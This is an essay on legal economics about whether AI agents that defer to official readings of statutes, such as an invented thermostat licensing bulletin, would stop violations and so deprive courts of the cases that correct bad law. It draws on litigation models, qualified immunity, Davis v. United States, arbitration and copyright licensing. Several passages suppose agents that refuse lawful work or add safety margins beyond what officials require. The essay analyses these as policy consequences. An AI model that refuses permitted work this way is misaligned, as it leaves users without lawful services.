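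Suppose we add obsolescence to the two-rule calculation, with a 2% chance each year that new technology or habits turn a good reading into a bad one, and ignore the chance of the reverse. The long-run share under the good reading is then bq / (bq + g(1 − q) + 0.02). At the invented rates for today's litigation, it is 69%. If both rates fall to a tenth of those levels, it is 31%, whereas without obsolescence it stayed at 80%. If only unrelated disputes remain, it is 25%. A proportional fall in litigation is therefore harmless in the long run only if circumstances don't change, because otherwise slower correction makes the law worse.

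The same point applies to courts that grow reluctant to overrule themselves. In Miceli's model, the strength of precedent affects how fast the law changes but not the mix of rules it settles into, as long as precedent is never absolutely binding. *When Common Law Ages* (2024) reports that American courts have become more inclined over two centuries to follow established paths. On Miceli's assumptions, this would only delay correction. If readings can also go out of date, it would lower the share of good ones, and deference by AI agents would add to a decline already under way.

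### When both sides expect the same result

A violation produces a ruling only if the two sides fail to settle. In the model from Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), each side estimates how a court would decide. If the facts are far from the line between legal and illegal conduct, both sides make similar estimates and settle. Trials come mainly from disputes near the line, where the two estimates can easily differ.

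Thompson sets out the standard arithmetic of settlement. A plaintiff who expects to win an amount J with probability P₁, at a legal cost of C₁, will accept any offer above P₁J − C₁. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chances at P₂, and expects legal costs of C₂, will pay up to P₂J + C₂. They can settle if the defendant's maximum is at least the plaintiff's minimum.

Say a homeowner sues an unlicensed installer for $20,000 over a ruined furnace, and the result depends on whether the installer needed a licence. The homeowner thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, the installer thinks he has a 60% chance, and a trial would cost each of them $5,000. She will take anything above $9,000 and he will pay up to $13,000, so they settle and no judge interprets the licensing statute. If a trial cost each only $2,000, she would want at least $12,000 and he would pay no more than $10,000, so they would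 go to trial.

AI can affect both parts of this calculation. Thompson expects generative AI to make lawyers' work cheaper, so that more disputes go to trial and accident law changes faster. He considers the effect on contract and property law uncertain, because AI also helps people write fuller contracts, which leave less to argue about. His forecast is the opposite of the worry about deference, but it assumes that disputes already exist. If the thermostat is never installed, there is no dispute to take to trial, however cheap lawyers become.

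AI might also make the two sides' predictions converge. If the homeowner and the installer ask the same model and it gives her a 55% chance of winning, they can settle even if a trial would cost them only $100 each. She will accept anything above $10,900, and he will pay up to $11,100. Kolt's "legal monoculture", in which a few underlying models supply most legal opinions, would therefore prevent cases after a violation has occurred as well as before. If both sides believe that a court would uphold the agency's bulletin, they will settle on that basis without a ruling, even if the court would have rejected the bulletin.

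Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, say that most models of litigation do not support this. Theory and data still support the more general claim that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes. If an agency won 90% of its cases, that would not show that 90% of its readings were right. The agency might have settled its weak cases, or the firms with the best arguments against its readings might have obeyed without going to court.

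### Courts learn only from the cases they get

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that even judges who want efficient rules lack the information to write them. Judges hear from people who broke a rule, or whose dealings went wrong under it, but not from people who complied, so they know little about how much of a burden compliance was or what those people would have done without the rule.

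Suppose a state has 200 unlicensed thermostat installers, half of them careful and half careless. The agency publishes its bulletin, and 90 of the careful installers stop, along with 30 of the careless ones. That leaves 10 careful installers and 70 careless ones who can be fined or sued. A judge who sees a fair sample of the remaining cases will find that seven in eight unlicensed installers are careless. She may well conclude that the bulletin is sensible, although half of the original installers were careful and most of those have lost their living.

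Hadfield's argument threatens Rubin's and Priest's conclusion because it makes q depend on who obeys. If the distorted sample of cases led courts to choose the good reading only 30% of the time, the good reading's long-run share in the two-rule example would fall from 80% to 63%, even at today's litigation rates. If violations also ceased and only unrelated disputes remained, that share would fall to 30%.

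AI agents would distort the sample of cases in their own way. All the firms that used them would stop appearing in court at the same time, leaving only firms that had kept their bookings on paper. A judge could not easily tell whether those firms were careless or just old-fashioned.

Parameswaran (2018), in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law*, models courts that don't know the ideal rule but can learn it from cases. Each ruling changes what people dare to do, which changes the cases that reach the court next. As the law develops, people lose the incentive to make legally controversial choices. The law then settles, but some uncertainty remains.

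Suppose, for example, that courts applying the thermostat statute have held that unlicensed work is legal on 24-volt wiring and illegal on 240-volt wiring. An installer who takes a 100-volt job may provoke a lawsuit, and a ruling on that job narrows the range of voltages whose legality is uncertain. After a few such rulings, the jobs in the remaining range aren't worth the legal risk, so installers stop taking them. Cases then stop arising, although nobody has found out exactly where unlicensed work becomes dangerous.

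Even without AI, then, people who respond to legal risk can leave courts partly uninformed. They stop when the expected penalty exceeds the profit, so a profitable enough job may still produce a case. An AI system that always defers would refuse the 100-volt job at any price if the agency's bulletin forbade it. The law would settle on the agency's first reading before the courts had learned anything. A court that expected few further cases might try to compensate by writing a broader opinion, but it would then be ruling on jobs it had no evidence about.

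### Constitutional and criminal law fit the models badly

Several of the models' assumptions fail in cases about constitutional rights or crimes, which include some of the most important cases about disobedience. Rubin and Priest assume that people who suffer more from a rule will spend more to fight it, which is plausible for railways and insurers. But the students at the Greensboro lunch counter suffered a great deal from segregation, and the chain of variety stores that owned the counter could have outspent them many times over. Efficiency also doesn't measure what was wrong with segregation, because a calculation of costs in dollars has no obvious place for equal treatment.

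Small financial stakes don't always prevent constitutional litigation. Griswold and Buxton took a $100 fine to the US Supreme Court because they wanted a ruling, which no settlement could have given them, even if both sides had agreed about the likely result. The settlement arithmetic leaves out litigants who want a ruling, so it understates how many cases they bring.

In criminal law, a government official decides whether to bring a case. The models assume that a bad rule raises the chance of litigation, but a prosecutor who expects to lose may prefer to leave the rule untested, as Connecticut did for decades with its contraception ban. Parameswaran and Samuel (2025), in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants*, find that plaintiffs, including regulators, have a similar incentive. They may settle or abandon a claim to avoid a ruling, even when litigation costs nothing.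 The same model predicts that defendants with long-run interests will sometimes create test cases to force a ruling. If AI agents deferred, defendants would lose their casual opportunities to create test cases, but regulators could still avoid court as easily as before.

The single chance q also misrepresents how courts overturn constitutional rulings. A trial judge cannot replace a Supreme Court precedent. The challenge has to survive several appeals, and then the Supreme Court has to agree to hear it. *When Common Law Ages* describes a few high-authority courts, above all the Supreme Court, as continuing to redirect the law through landmark rulings. In such a system, one well-chosen case may change the law after a thousand ordinary cases have left it as it was, so a fall in total litigation is weak evidence of a change in the rate of correction.

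Landes and Posner's data are weak evidence that constitutional precedents go out of date faster than others. In the appeals court decisions of 1974 and 1975, citations to Supreme Court rulings were on average 12.6 years old in constitutional cases, 16.2 years old in criminal cases and 33.8 years old in common-law cases. If these differences reflect how quickly precedents go out of date, a shortage of new rulings would do the most damage in constitutional law, where the models fit worst. But the constitutional figure comes from only 17 cases, and the Supreme Court had issued many constitutional rulings in the preceding years, so judges had plenty of recent ones to cite.

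### Where the models disagree

The models conflict on what it means when a rule stops producing cases. For Rubin and Priest, it suggests that the rule is efficient and nobody has much reason to challenge it. For Priest and Klein, it may mean only that everyone can predict what a court would do, whether or not the court would be right. In Parameswaran's model, people may have learned to avoid conduct where the law is unclear. Deference by AI agents would produce the same lack of cases, so a low number of lawsuits could not show whether the law was in good condition.

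The models also differ on whether bad rules attract more litigation. Miceli's 2008 model compares a rule that makes injurers pay for every accident they cause with a rule that never makes them pay. Making injurers pay encourages them to be careful, which reduces accidents, but a larger share of accidents goes to trial because victims are more likely to win. Either rule may therefore produce more trials, and either may be the efficient one, depending on the costs of litigation and precautions.

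Deference can have the opposite effect if people litigate good readings more often than bad ones. If the rates in the two-rule example are swapped, so that people litigate the good reading with chance 0.20 a year and the bad one with chance 0.05, the law spends only 20% of its time under the good reading. If violations then stop and unrelated disputes bring both readings to court equally often, the share rises to 50%. On those assumptions, obedient agents would improve the law in the long run, because good readings would no longer be challenged more often than bad ones.

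Rubin and Priest's optimism has lost support among later economists. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, thought that this literature overstated the tendency towards efficiency. An encyclopedia entry, *Judge Made Law*, says that evolutionary models have proved useful for other purposes but have not explained why the common law would be efficient. In some later models, lawyers and others who profit from litigation push the law towards inefficient rules. Fon and Parisi (2002), in *Litigation and the Evolution of Legal Remedies*, stress that plaintiffs consider judges' ideology when deciding which cases to bring. More litigation would then give courts more of the cases that particular plaintiffs wanted decided.

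One of the few direct tests also found no steady improvement. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) examined 461 state appeal decisions from 1970 to 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes, which limits when people can sue outside a contract for purely financial harm. The law did not settle anywhere during that period, and it developed differently in different states. Construction should suit Rubin's and Priest's argument, because it is a commercial field with repeat players and large sums at stake. One rule in one industry cannot refute the argument, but the result makes the 80% starting point in the two-rule example look generous.

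## What happened where courts lost their cases?

The rates in the two-rule model are invented, so its results show only what could happen. But courts have lost rulings, or whole classes of cases, in several areas of law. American judges may dismiss many lawsuits against officials without deciding whether the officials broke the law. Since 2011, some defendants who prove that a police search was illegal have gained nothing by it. Private arbitrators decide many disputes that would otherwise go to a judge.

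### Lawsuits against officials

People can sue American officials for damages over violations of their constitutional rights. But under a doctrine called qualified immunity, which the Supreme Court put into its modern form in 1982, an official is not liable unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, the plaintiff often has to find a published decision that condemned the same conduct in the same circumstances (Tiezzi, McNamara and Pohl, *Unaccountable*, 2024). The decision must come from the Supreme Court or the federal appeals court for that region.

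Suppose a licensing agency inspector searches an installer's van without a warrant, and the installer sues. No earlier case concerns inspectors searching vans. If the judge dismisses the lawsuit for that reason alone, without deciding whether the search was legal, there will still be no ruling on such searches when the inspector searches a second van, and he will be immune from suit again.

In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court tried to break this loop. It told judges to decide first whether the official had violated the Constitution, and only then whether the right had been clearly established. The first installer might still lose, but a ruling that the search was illegal would expose the inspector to damages the next time. The Court made this order optional in *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009). It accepted that deciding the constitutional question first helped precedent develop, especially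 on questions that seldom come up in other kinds of case. But Kerr's *Fourth Amendment Remedies and Development of the Law* describes how the required order often made judges answer difficult questions that the parties had argued badly.

#### How often judges skip the question

Nielson and Walker (2015), in *The New Qualified Immunity*, studied how judges used their new freedom. They read more than 800 published and unpublished appeals court decisions (844 over three years, covering 1,460 claims, according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog). According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, courts skipped the constitutional question in about one in four cases before *Saucier*, fewer than 6% while it was in force, and about one in four after *Pearson*. The rate fell when the Supreme Court imposed the rule and rose again when the Court lifted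 it, so the rule is the most likely cause.

By a rough estimate, this alone slows the law only slightly. If judges answer 94% of the constitutional questions that plaintiffs raise, it takes 1.1 lawsuits on average to get an answer to one. If they answer 75%, it takes 1.3. But many answers don't bind later judges. Ricks (2026), in *Suppressing Constitutional Law*, reports that federal appeals courts label 65% of their immunity opinions "non-precedent". If they apply the label equally often to opinions that answer the question and to opinions that skip it, a binding answer takes nearly four lawsuits at the 75% rate. It would take about three at the 94% rate under the *Saucier* rule. On these assumptions, the labelling slows the law more than *Pearson* does.

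An average can also obscure a severe shortage of rulings on particular questions. Nielson and Walker conclude that fears of "constitutional stagnation" may contain some truth, because courts may be leaving certain types of constitutional questions undecided even though they decide such questions most of the time. Judges presumably have the most reason to avoid hard or controversial questions. If they skipped questions about a new surveillance device nine times in ten, an answer would take ten lawsuits on average, and the overall figures would barely change.

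#### Which answers they give

The content of the rulings also changed after *Pearson*, with courts less often finding a violation and then granting immunity. *Saucier* was meant to produce such rulings, which warn officials about future conduct without making them pay damages for past conduct. Nielson and Walker found only 43 of these opinions, about 5% of their sample, and the Volokh Conspiracy post, based on a reading of all 43, reports little constitutional innovation in them. *Pearson* may not have caused the decline. The Jotwell review suggests that federal judges may have become less willing to recognise new rights.

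Results also depended on where the plaintiff sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the constitutional question 37% of the time, and the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached it 57.6% of the time. Yet the Ninth Circuit found violations 16.4% of the time and the Fifth only 1.3%. The rates for reaching the question are well below the national three in four, so they probably describe a narrower group of claims. Appeals courts often follow one another's decisions, so a few may gain outsized influence on constitutional law.

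*Strategic Immunity*, Nielson and Walker's second article on the same kind of data (2016), looked at the judges' politics. Three judges usually hear a federal appeal. Panels made up entirely of Republican appointees were more likely to use their discretion to hold that no violation had occurred, and panels of Democratic appointees were more likely to recognise new rights. When judges can choose which questions to answer, the law may therefore develop in a different direction as well as more slowly.

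#### More appeals, fewer answers

The courts still had plenty of lawsuits during these years. Tiezzi and colleagues used algorithms to sort 7,173 appeals court opinions that mention qualified immunity, and found at least 5,526 appeals between 2010 and 2020 in which the doctrine was central or was at least raised. The yearly average rose by 20% from the first half of the period to the second, even as civil appeals overall fell. The researchers wrote for the Institute for Justice, which represents people who sue officials and wants the courts or Congress to abolish the doctrine, but that is unlikely to have distorted a simple count of appeals.

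In the same count, officials won outright in 59% of these appeals and plaintiffs in 24%. *Courts Grant Qualified Immunity to Cops in More Than Half of Cases* (Ciaramella, 2020) summarises a smaller Reuters study of 252 opinions about police from 2015 to 2019, in which the police won 57% of the time. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Reuters also found that appeals courts increasingly left undecided whether officers had used excessive force. The number of cases therefore rose while judges answered a smaller share of the questions in them, which made caseload a misleading measure of the state of this law.

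Appeals data leave out lawsuits that nobody files. According to another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, immunity discourages some lawyers from taking cases, particularly those that involve novel rights or little money. Like the cases that AI agents would prevent by deferring, these leave no court record. But when a lawyer declines a case, there is still a person whom the official wronged, and that person may find another lawyer.

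### Winning the argument and losing the case

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Courts enforce it mainly through the exclusionary rule, which stops prosecutors from using evidence the police obtained illegally. A defendant therefore has a strong reason to challenge a search, since he may go free without the evidence.

Kerr argues that most of the law on searches developed because of this incentive. Before the Supreme Court adopted the exclusionary rule for federal cases in 1914, questions about searches rarely reached a court. The Court made its first major statement about searches in 1878, in passing, and issued its first two major holdings in 1886 and 1906. In 1961 it extended the rule to the states, whose officers do most of the policing, and by 1969 it had set basic rules on stopping and frisking suspects, on wiretaps and on searches during an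 arrest. The Court was also becoming more interested in defendants' rights in those years, so the rule doesn't explain all of the change, but the change from the previous century was large.

Courts did not need many successful challenges to develop the law in this way. According to research that Justice Stephen Breyer cited in 2011, defendants ask judges to exclude evidence in about 7% of criminal cases, and about 12% of these requests succeed. Judges therefore exclude evidence in fewer than 1% of criminal cases, but defendants keep bringing challenges because they have a chance of winning something.

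#### Davis v. United States

The Supreme Court's *Davis v. United States* (2011) removed that chance for one group of defendants. In April 2007, police in Greenville, Alabama, stopped a car and arrested the driver for drunk driving and her passenger, Willie Davis, for giving a false name. They handcuffed both and put them in separate patrol cars. Then they searched the empty car and found a revolver in Davis's jacket. Davis had a felony conviction, so having a gun was a crime.

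The federal appeals court for Alabama had long approved such searches. It relied on *New York v. Belton* (1981), in which the Supreme Court allowed an officer to search a car after arresting the people in it. Davis's lawyer conceded that the police had followed this precedent but objected to keep the issue open for appeal. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), which barred most searches of this kind once the people arrested can no longer reach the car.

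The new rule applied to Davis because his case was not yet over, so the police had violated his rights. The Court still upheld his conviction, by seven votes to two. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the exclusionary rule exists only to deter police misconduct, and that officers who obey binding precedent have done nothing a court should want to deter.

Davis argued that this would stunt the law's development. If a defendant cannot get the evidence excluded even when he persuades a court that its precedent was wrong, he has no reason to challenge the precedent. Kerr, his lawyer, later made the point more generally. Courts decide only disputes in which something is at stake, and the cases that develop the law usually involve officers who did nothing blameworthy, because the law was unclear or seemed to allow what they did. A court that grants remedies only against blameworthy officers will therefore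 withhold them in the cases from which it would learn most.

#### The Court's reply and the dissent

Alito answered first that helping defendants overturn precedents had never been a purpose of the exclusionary rule. He then denied that the law would suffer, because the Supreme Court reviews criminal convictions from 12 federal appeals courts and the highest courts of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Even if many of these courts approve a type of search, defendants elsewhere still have good reason to challenge it, and the Supreme Court can take one of their cases.

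That reply doesn't work for the Supreme Court's own precedents, which bind every court in the country. Alito said that the Court rarely overruled its decisions on searches, and had last done so in the relevant way more than forty years earlier. He added that defendants could still argue that a precedent didn't cover their facts. If the law did stop developing, he said, the Court might one day exclude the evidence only for the defendant who persuaded it to overrule a precedent. He also noted in a footnote that people can still sue a city over searches that follow its official policy, because cities have no qualified immunity.

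Breyer, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, asked how an appeals court would ever reconsider its own mistaken precedent. A defendant would lose his case even if the court accepted his constitutional argument, so he would have no reason to make it. It seemed unfair to Breyer to reward only the first successful challenger, because others with identical claims would stay in prison. The Court had adopted a similar approach in 1965 and abandoned it in 1987.

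Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Davis should lose but stressed that the police had followed settled law. She left open what should happen where the law is unsettled. Quoting an earlier decision, she warned that if officers could always use the evidence from a doubtful search, they would have little reason to "err on the side of constitutional behavior".

Alito and Breyer both made predictions, and neither said how many defendants would stop challenging precedents. Kerr's history supports Breyer on the importance of incentives. But courts before 1914 offered hardly any remedy anywhere, whereas *Davis* removed one remedy in places where a court had already ruled.

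### Would the reply survive universal deference?

Alito's reply depends on courts reaching different conclusions. Suppose each of the 63 courts he listed has a 2% chance (an invented figure) each year of breaking with the prevailing view of some type of search, provided the question is still open there. If it is open in all 63 and they act independently, the chance that at least one breaks with that view in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁶³, or about 72%. If it is open in only five, the chance is about 10%. If it is open in none, the Supreme Court has no disagreement to resolve.

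*Gant* began this way. Most courts thought that *Belton* allowed police to search a car even after locking its occupants in a patrol car. The Arizona Supreme Court noticed that the officer in *Belton* had been alone with four people who were not handcuffed, and held that the decision did not cover a suspect the police had already secured. If Arizona's judges had treated the majority view as binding, *Gant* would have ended there, unless the U.S. Supreme Court had chosen to review a ruling that followed the majority.

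AI agents could preserve or eliminate this variety, depending on whose readings they follow. Suppose an appeal court in one state upholds the thermostat bulletin. An agent that defers only to authorities with power over its user will stop taking these jobs in that state but continue in a neighbouring state where no official has ruled on the question. The neighbouring state's courts may then get a case and reach a different conclusion. But if developers make agents follow the strictest reading from any state, one state's ruling would end the work in all fifty, including those where the question was legally open.

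Kerr saw a similar danger in the reasoning of *Davis*. An officer who relies on rulings from other regions is no more to blame than one who relies on a ruling from his own. If blame is all that matters, courts should admit the evidence in both cases. Defendants in jurisdictions where the question is still open would then lose the incentive to litigate that Alito was counting on.

The precedent in *Davis* permitted a search, so when officers followed it, the defendant had a reason to object. Similarly, if the licensing statute were read loosely, there would still be homeowners with a reason to sue.

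#### Officials who obey a ruling they think is wrong

Kerr discusses *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) alongside *Davis*. Bob Camreta, a child protection worker in Oregon, interviewed a nine-year-old girl at school because he feared that her father was abusing her. A police officer sat in, and neither man had a warrant. The girl's mother sued. The Ninth Circuit granted both men immunity but announced that such interviews would be prohibited without a warrant in future.

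The officials had won, and winners normally cannot appeal. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that without an appeal, they would have to either obey a rule they thought was wrong, with no way to contest it, or defy it and risk paying damages to get it before a court again. She held that officials in this position may usually appeal even though they won. The Court then set the warrant rule aside without deciding whether it was right, because the girl had moved to Florida and was almost eighteen, so she no longer had a stake in it.

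Obedient thermostat firms would be in the same trap as those officials, and *Camreta* shows that courts can provide a way out before anyone disobeys. But that way out may be narrow. Camreta was already in a lawsuit, and his state employer had lawyers to pursue it, whereas a firm whose AI agent quietly stops offering thermostat work has no lawsuit and no lawyers pursuing one.

### When one channel closes, are the others open?

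American judges who limit one remedy often say that the law can develop through another. In *Pearson*, the Supreme Court said that constitutional law also develops outside lawsuits in which officials can claim immunity, since defendants challenge searches in criminal trials. In *Davis*, which limited those challenges, the Court said the law could develop through civil lawsuits. Alito wrote both opinions. Kerr complains that each line of cases relies on the other while both remedies shrink.

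He also explains why the remaining routes to court are seldom used. Innocent people searched by the police have usually lost too little money to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and a convicted person often cannot sue over a search if winning would cast doubt on the conviction. A city is liable only where its employee followed an official policy or established custom, and few cities have formal policies on particular kinds of search. Someone who wants a court to forbid a practice in advance must show a real and immediate threat that it will happen to him. People can show this for roadblocks and drug-testing programmes, which affect many people repeatedly, but seldom for an ordinary search.

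The argument about deferential AI has the same weak point in its fifth premise, which holds that no other source of rulings would make up for the loss of violations. A critic can name several other sources, and each may be available in principle. Kerr's survey gives reason to ask how many rulings each one actually produces, and whether the change that ends violations will also reduce the rulings from other sources.

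### Private arbitration

Parties who agree to arbitrate take their dispute to a private decision-maker, whose award binds them and usually stays confidential. An arbitrator may have to interpret the same statute as a judge, but the award sets no precedent. Landes and Posner argued in their 1978 paper on adjudication that this is because the parties are paying to end their own dispute, while most of the benefit of a carefully explained rule would go to strangers.

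Myriam Gilles, an American law professor, argued in *The Day Doctrine Died* (2016) that arbitration threatened to stop law from developing in areas such as consumer and employment disputes. Companies put arbitration clauses in their standard contracts, often with a term that bars customers or workers from suing as a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court prevented California from treating such terms in consumer contracts as unfair and unenforceable. Few people will arbitrate a $30 complaint alone, so these clauses can keep a dispute out of court and also discourage the customer from pursuing it anywhere else.

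In England the argument has been about businesses, which usually choose arbitration knowingly. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, a party can appeal to a court on a point of English law unless the contract excludes appeals. But if the other side objects, the appeal needs the court's permission, which is normally given only if the award is obviously wrong, or if the question is of general public importance and the award is at least open to serious doubt. Lord Thomas, then the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, argued in a 2016 lecture that appeals should be easier because these limits were depriving judges of the cases they needed to keep commercial law up to date.

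Defenders of arbitration replied that businesses pay for a quick, private and final answer, and shouldn't have to finance the improvement of the law for everyone else. If London forced appeals on them, they could arbitrate in another city. Parliament has so far sided with the defenders, leaving the rule on appeals unchanged in the Arbitration Act 2025. In the American debate, defenders add that arbitration can be cheaper than a lawsuit, and that many small claims would never have reached a judge anyway.

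It is hard to measure how much law has gone undeveloped, because most of the arbitration awards that would show which questions keep recurring are secret. If arbitrators published awards without the parties' names, lawyers could at least see where arbitrators disagreed about a statute, and a legislature could settle the point.

### At which step the case disappears

In each of these areas, the sequence from an act to a precedent breaks at a different step.

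| | Does the disputed act happen? | Does anyone contest it? | Who rules on the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity after *Pearson* | Yes | Often, though some lawyers decline novel claims | A judge, in about three cases in four |
| *Davis* | Yes | Less often where precedent is settled | A judge, if a defendant still raises the point |
| Arbitration | Yes | Often, though small claims may lapse | An arbitrator, usually in private |
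| AI agents that defer to a prohibition | No | Only if someone sues without a violation | Usually nobody |

The first three rows support part of the worry by analogy. Judges who are allowed to skip a hard question do so more often, and the immunity figures are good evidence of this because the rate moved in both directions. The evidence that defendants stop challenging precedents when they cannot benefit is mostly historical. The argument about arbitration is plausible, but the loss is largely unmeasured. None of the three shows that the law became worse, as measured by how many official readings a court would reject after full argument.

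The analogy is also imperfect because the actors differ. Immunity and *Davis* concern officials who may have gone too far, and the people they harmed still want a remedy. A mistaken thermostat bulletin harms installers who gave up work and customers who never received an offer, but no event marks their loss. Copyright licensing is a closer comparison, since users who pay for permission they may not need never become defendants.

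Full deference would also be harder to undo. *Saucier* cut the share of skipped questions from about a quarter to under 6%. This required no extra lawsuits, because the disputes were already in court and judges only had to answer the questions they raised. The Supreme Court could restore that rule, and Parliament could widen appeals from arbitrators. But if every firm had obeyed the thermostat bulletin and nobody had sued, no change in procedure would let a judge rule on it.

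## Can obedience itself change what the law requires?

Many legal rules depend partly on what people usually do, so the law may not stay the same just because no case arises. Judges ask whether a driver took ordinary care, what a phrase means in a trade, or whether film-makers normally pay for a clip. If everyone obeys an official reading for years, their obedience becomes evidence when such a question reaches a court, and a reading that was mistaken when officials announced it can then become the law.

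### Licences that film-makers may not need

The American law professor James Gibson described this process in copyright law in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007). He imagines a film-maker making a documentary in Cleveland about lost factory jobs. A former factory worker sings two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song to the camera while holding a copy of Newsweek. The film-maker may not need permission to show this, because a defence called fair use allows some copying without a licence. But courts decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors, so her lawyer cannot promise she would win.

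If she lost, a court could stop her from showing the film and award damages far above the price of a licence. Her insurer and distributors worry even about claims that would fail. Insurance applications typically require film-makers to report every intellectual property claim against them in the past five years, successful or not. So she buys the licences. One film that reportedly cost $218 to make needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would accept it.

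The most important of the four factors is the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. The reasoning can become circular, because an owner loses a fee only if he had a right to charge one, which is what the court is trying to decide. Courts try to avoid this circularity by counting only markets that exist or that owners are likely to develop. But cautious users can create such a market by paying for permission.

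Gibson illustrates the steps with invented odds. In the first year, nobody sells licences for a certain kind of clip, and a user has an 80% chance of winning on fair use. He pays anyway because losing would be costly. Others do the same, and by the third year there is an active market. In the fourth year, a user who refuses to pay has only about a 20% chance of winning, because a court would now count the missing fee against him. Similar uses that were once plainly fair also become doubtful, and cautious users start paying for those. This can all happen without a new statute or ruling.

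People who refuse to pay for copyright licences do little to stop courts from treating other people's payments as a reason to require them. They tend to work on small projects and keep quiet about what they copy, while copyright owners have good reason to advertise the licences they sell. Anyone who refuses alone also has a weaker defence because his competitors have paid. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), publishers had persuaded many copy shops to pay fees for the packs of readings they printed for university courses. One shop refused, and a federal appeals court rejected its fair use defence, relying partly on the fees that other shops were paying. Judge Gilbert Merritt argued in dissent that if the publishers had no right to those fees, the court should not use them to justify further fees.

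In *Rights Accretion Redux*, Gibson (2020) corrects parts of his earlier argument. He says he overstated the role of risk aversion, since legal fees and the threat of an injunction can push even a bold user towards a licence. He had also thought that users could not organise, but documentary makers agreed on a statement of what they considered fair use and persuaded their insurers to accept it. Other scholars have sorted the case law into types and argue that fair use is reasonably predictable. Gibson is unconvinced, and says he advises his own clients to buy licences even when he is fairly confident they would win. He offers a plausible mechanism and a handful of cases, which are not enough to measure how much fair use has shrunk.

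A film company's AI agent that deferred to a strict official reading of fair use would buy a licence every time. If such agents could also find the owner and pay within seconds, a licensing market that took three years to form in Gibson's example might form in weeks.

### When practice moves the rule

Gibson (2008) argues in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* that practice can shift a rule in this way only if courts look to practice when they apply the rule and practice differs from what the rule requires. In his speed limit examples, a posted limit of 55 miles per hour stays at 55 however people drive. A limit that reset every day to the average speed would keep falling if drivers stayed slightly below it. A rule that required a "safe" speed would be in between, because a court would consider accident studies as well as drivers' habits.

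Suppose the speed limit L moves a fraction w of the way towards the average speed p each year, so that L(t+1) = (1 − w)L(t) + w × p(t). If w is 0, the limit never changes, and if w is 1, it equals the previous year's average speed. The table uses a starting limit of 55 and w = 0.2.

| How people drive | Limit after ten years | Limit in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the current limit | 55 | 55 |
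| At 45, because the police announce that anything faster is unsafe | About 46 | 45 |
| Always 5 below the current limit | 45 | Keeps falling |

AI agents that defer would drive at 45, and the limit would move towards the police's reading and stop there. Agents that add a safety margin would push the limit below anything an official had asked for. Developers have a reason to add one. Gibson cites work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, who showed that people do more than a vague rule requires when extra caution is a small burden and they might be penalised even if they comply.

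The effect should therefore be strongest for standards such as "reasonable", "customary" and "fair", and weakest for rules that state a number. A licensing statute is in between, because its words don't change but a judge may consider how the trade understands them.

### Negligence and common precautions

Someone is negligent if he fails to take reasonable care, and courts judge reasonable care partly by what others do. Gibson describes a doctor who is almost sure that a patient's swollen lymph node is only infected. She orders an ultrasound anyway, in case a jury later blames her for missing a cancer. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes part of reasonable care, and a doctor who wants to be safe from liability must order a biopsy as well.

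American courts have traditionally let doctors' customs define reasonable care. Some states also protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. If AI agents wrote most treatment plans and all of them followed the same official guideline, a doctor who disagreed might have no such minority to cite. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein made a related argument in 2008, summarised in Jotwell, that a doctor who tries a new treatment departs from custom and so risks looking unreasonable if it harms the patient.

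Malpractice law has been moving away from the custom-based standard of care. Peters (2024) says that many states have abandoned it and that others ignore it in practice. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, finished a restatement of malpractice law. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that under the restatement's "reasonable physician" test, custom informs the standard of care but does not determine it.

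But juries may give custom more weight than the formal rule does. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues describe research on how people judge whether omitting a precaution was negligent. Jurors tend to care much more about how common the precaution is than about its cost or effectiveness, although most scholars think they should do the opposite. Language models share this bias. The research compared perceptions of reasonableness, so it doesn't show how often custom decides real trials.

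If jurors do reason this way, a firm could look careless for skipping a precaution that every other firm's AI agent takes, even if the precaution is useless. Agents with the same bias could also spread the precaution without a court's involvement. Each would take it because the others did, and then treat its widespread use as evidence that it was reasonable.

### Agency readings that nobody contests

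For forty years, federal judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was a permissible one, even when they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Chevron* (1984) and overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

This gives people who dispute an agency's reading a better chance in court, but courts still give some weight to an old reading. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency's interpretation may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since. He added that the government's long-standing practice can inform a court's view of the law but not bind the court.

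An agency can more easily keep its reading of a law consistent when nobody challenges it. In *Davies Warehouse Co. v. Bowles* (1944), which Roberts cites, the Court rejected a price regulator's reading that had "hardly seasoned" into a settled practice. If AI agents always defer, even a poor reading has time to become settled practice, because the agency never has to defend it or retreat from it. After ten years, the agency can show a judge an unbroken record.

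The thermostat bulletin would benefit less than most because the agency issued it long after the legislature passed the statute, and state courts have their own rules about agencies' readings of state law. Obedience would be more likely to change what a new federal statute requires. If an agency published its reading within a month and every AI agent adopted it that day, the reading would be both early and consistent.

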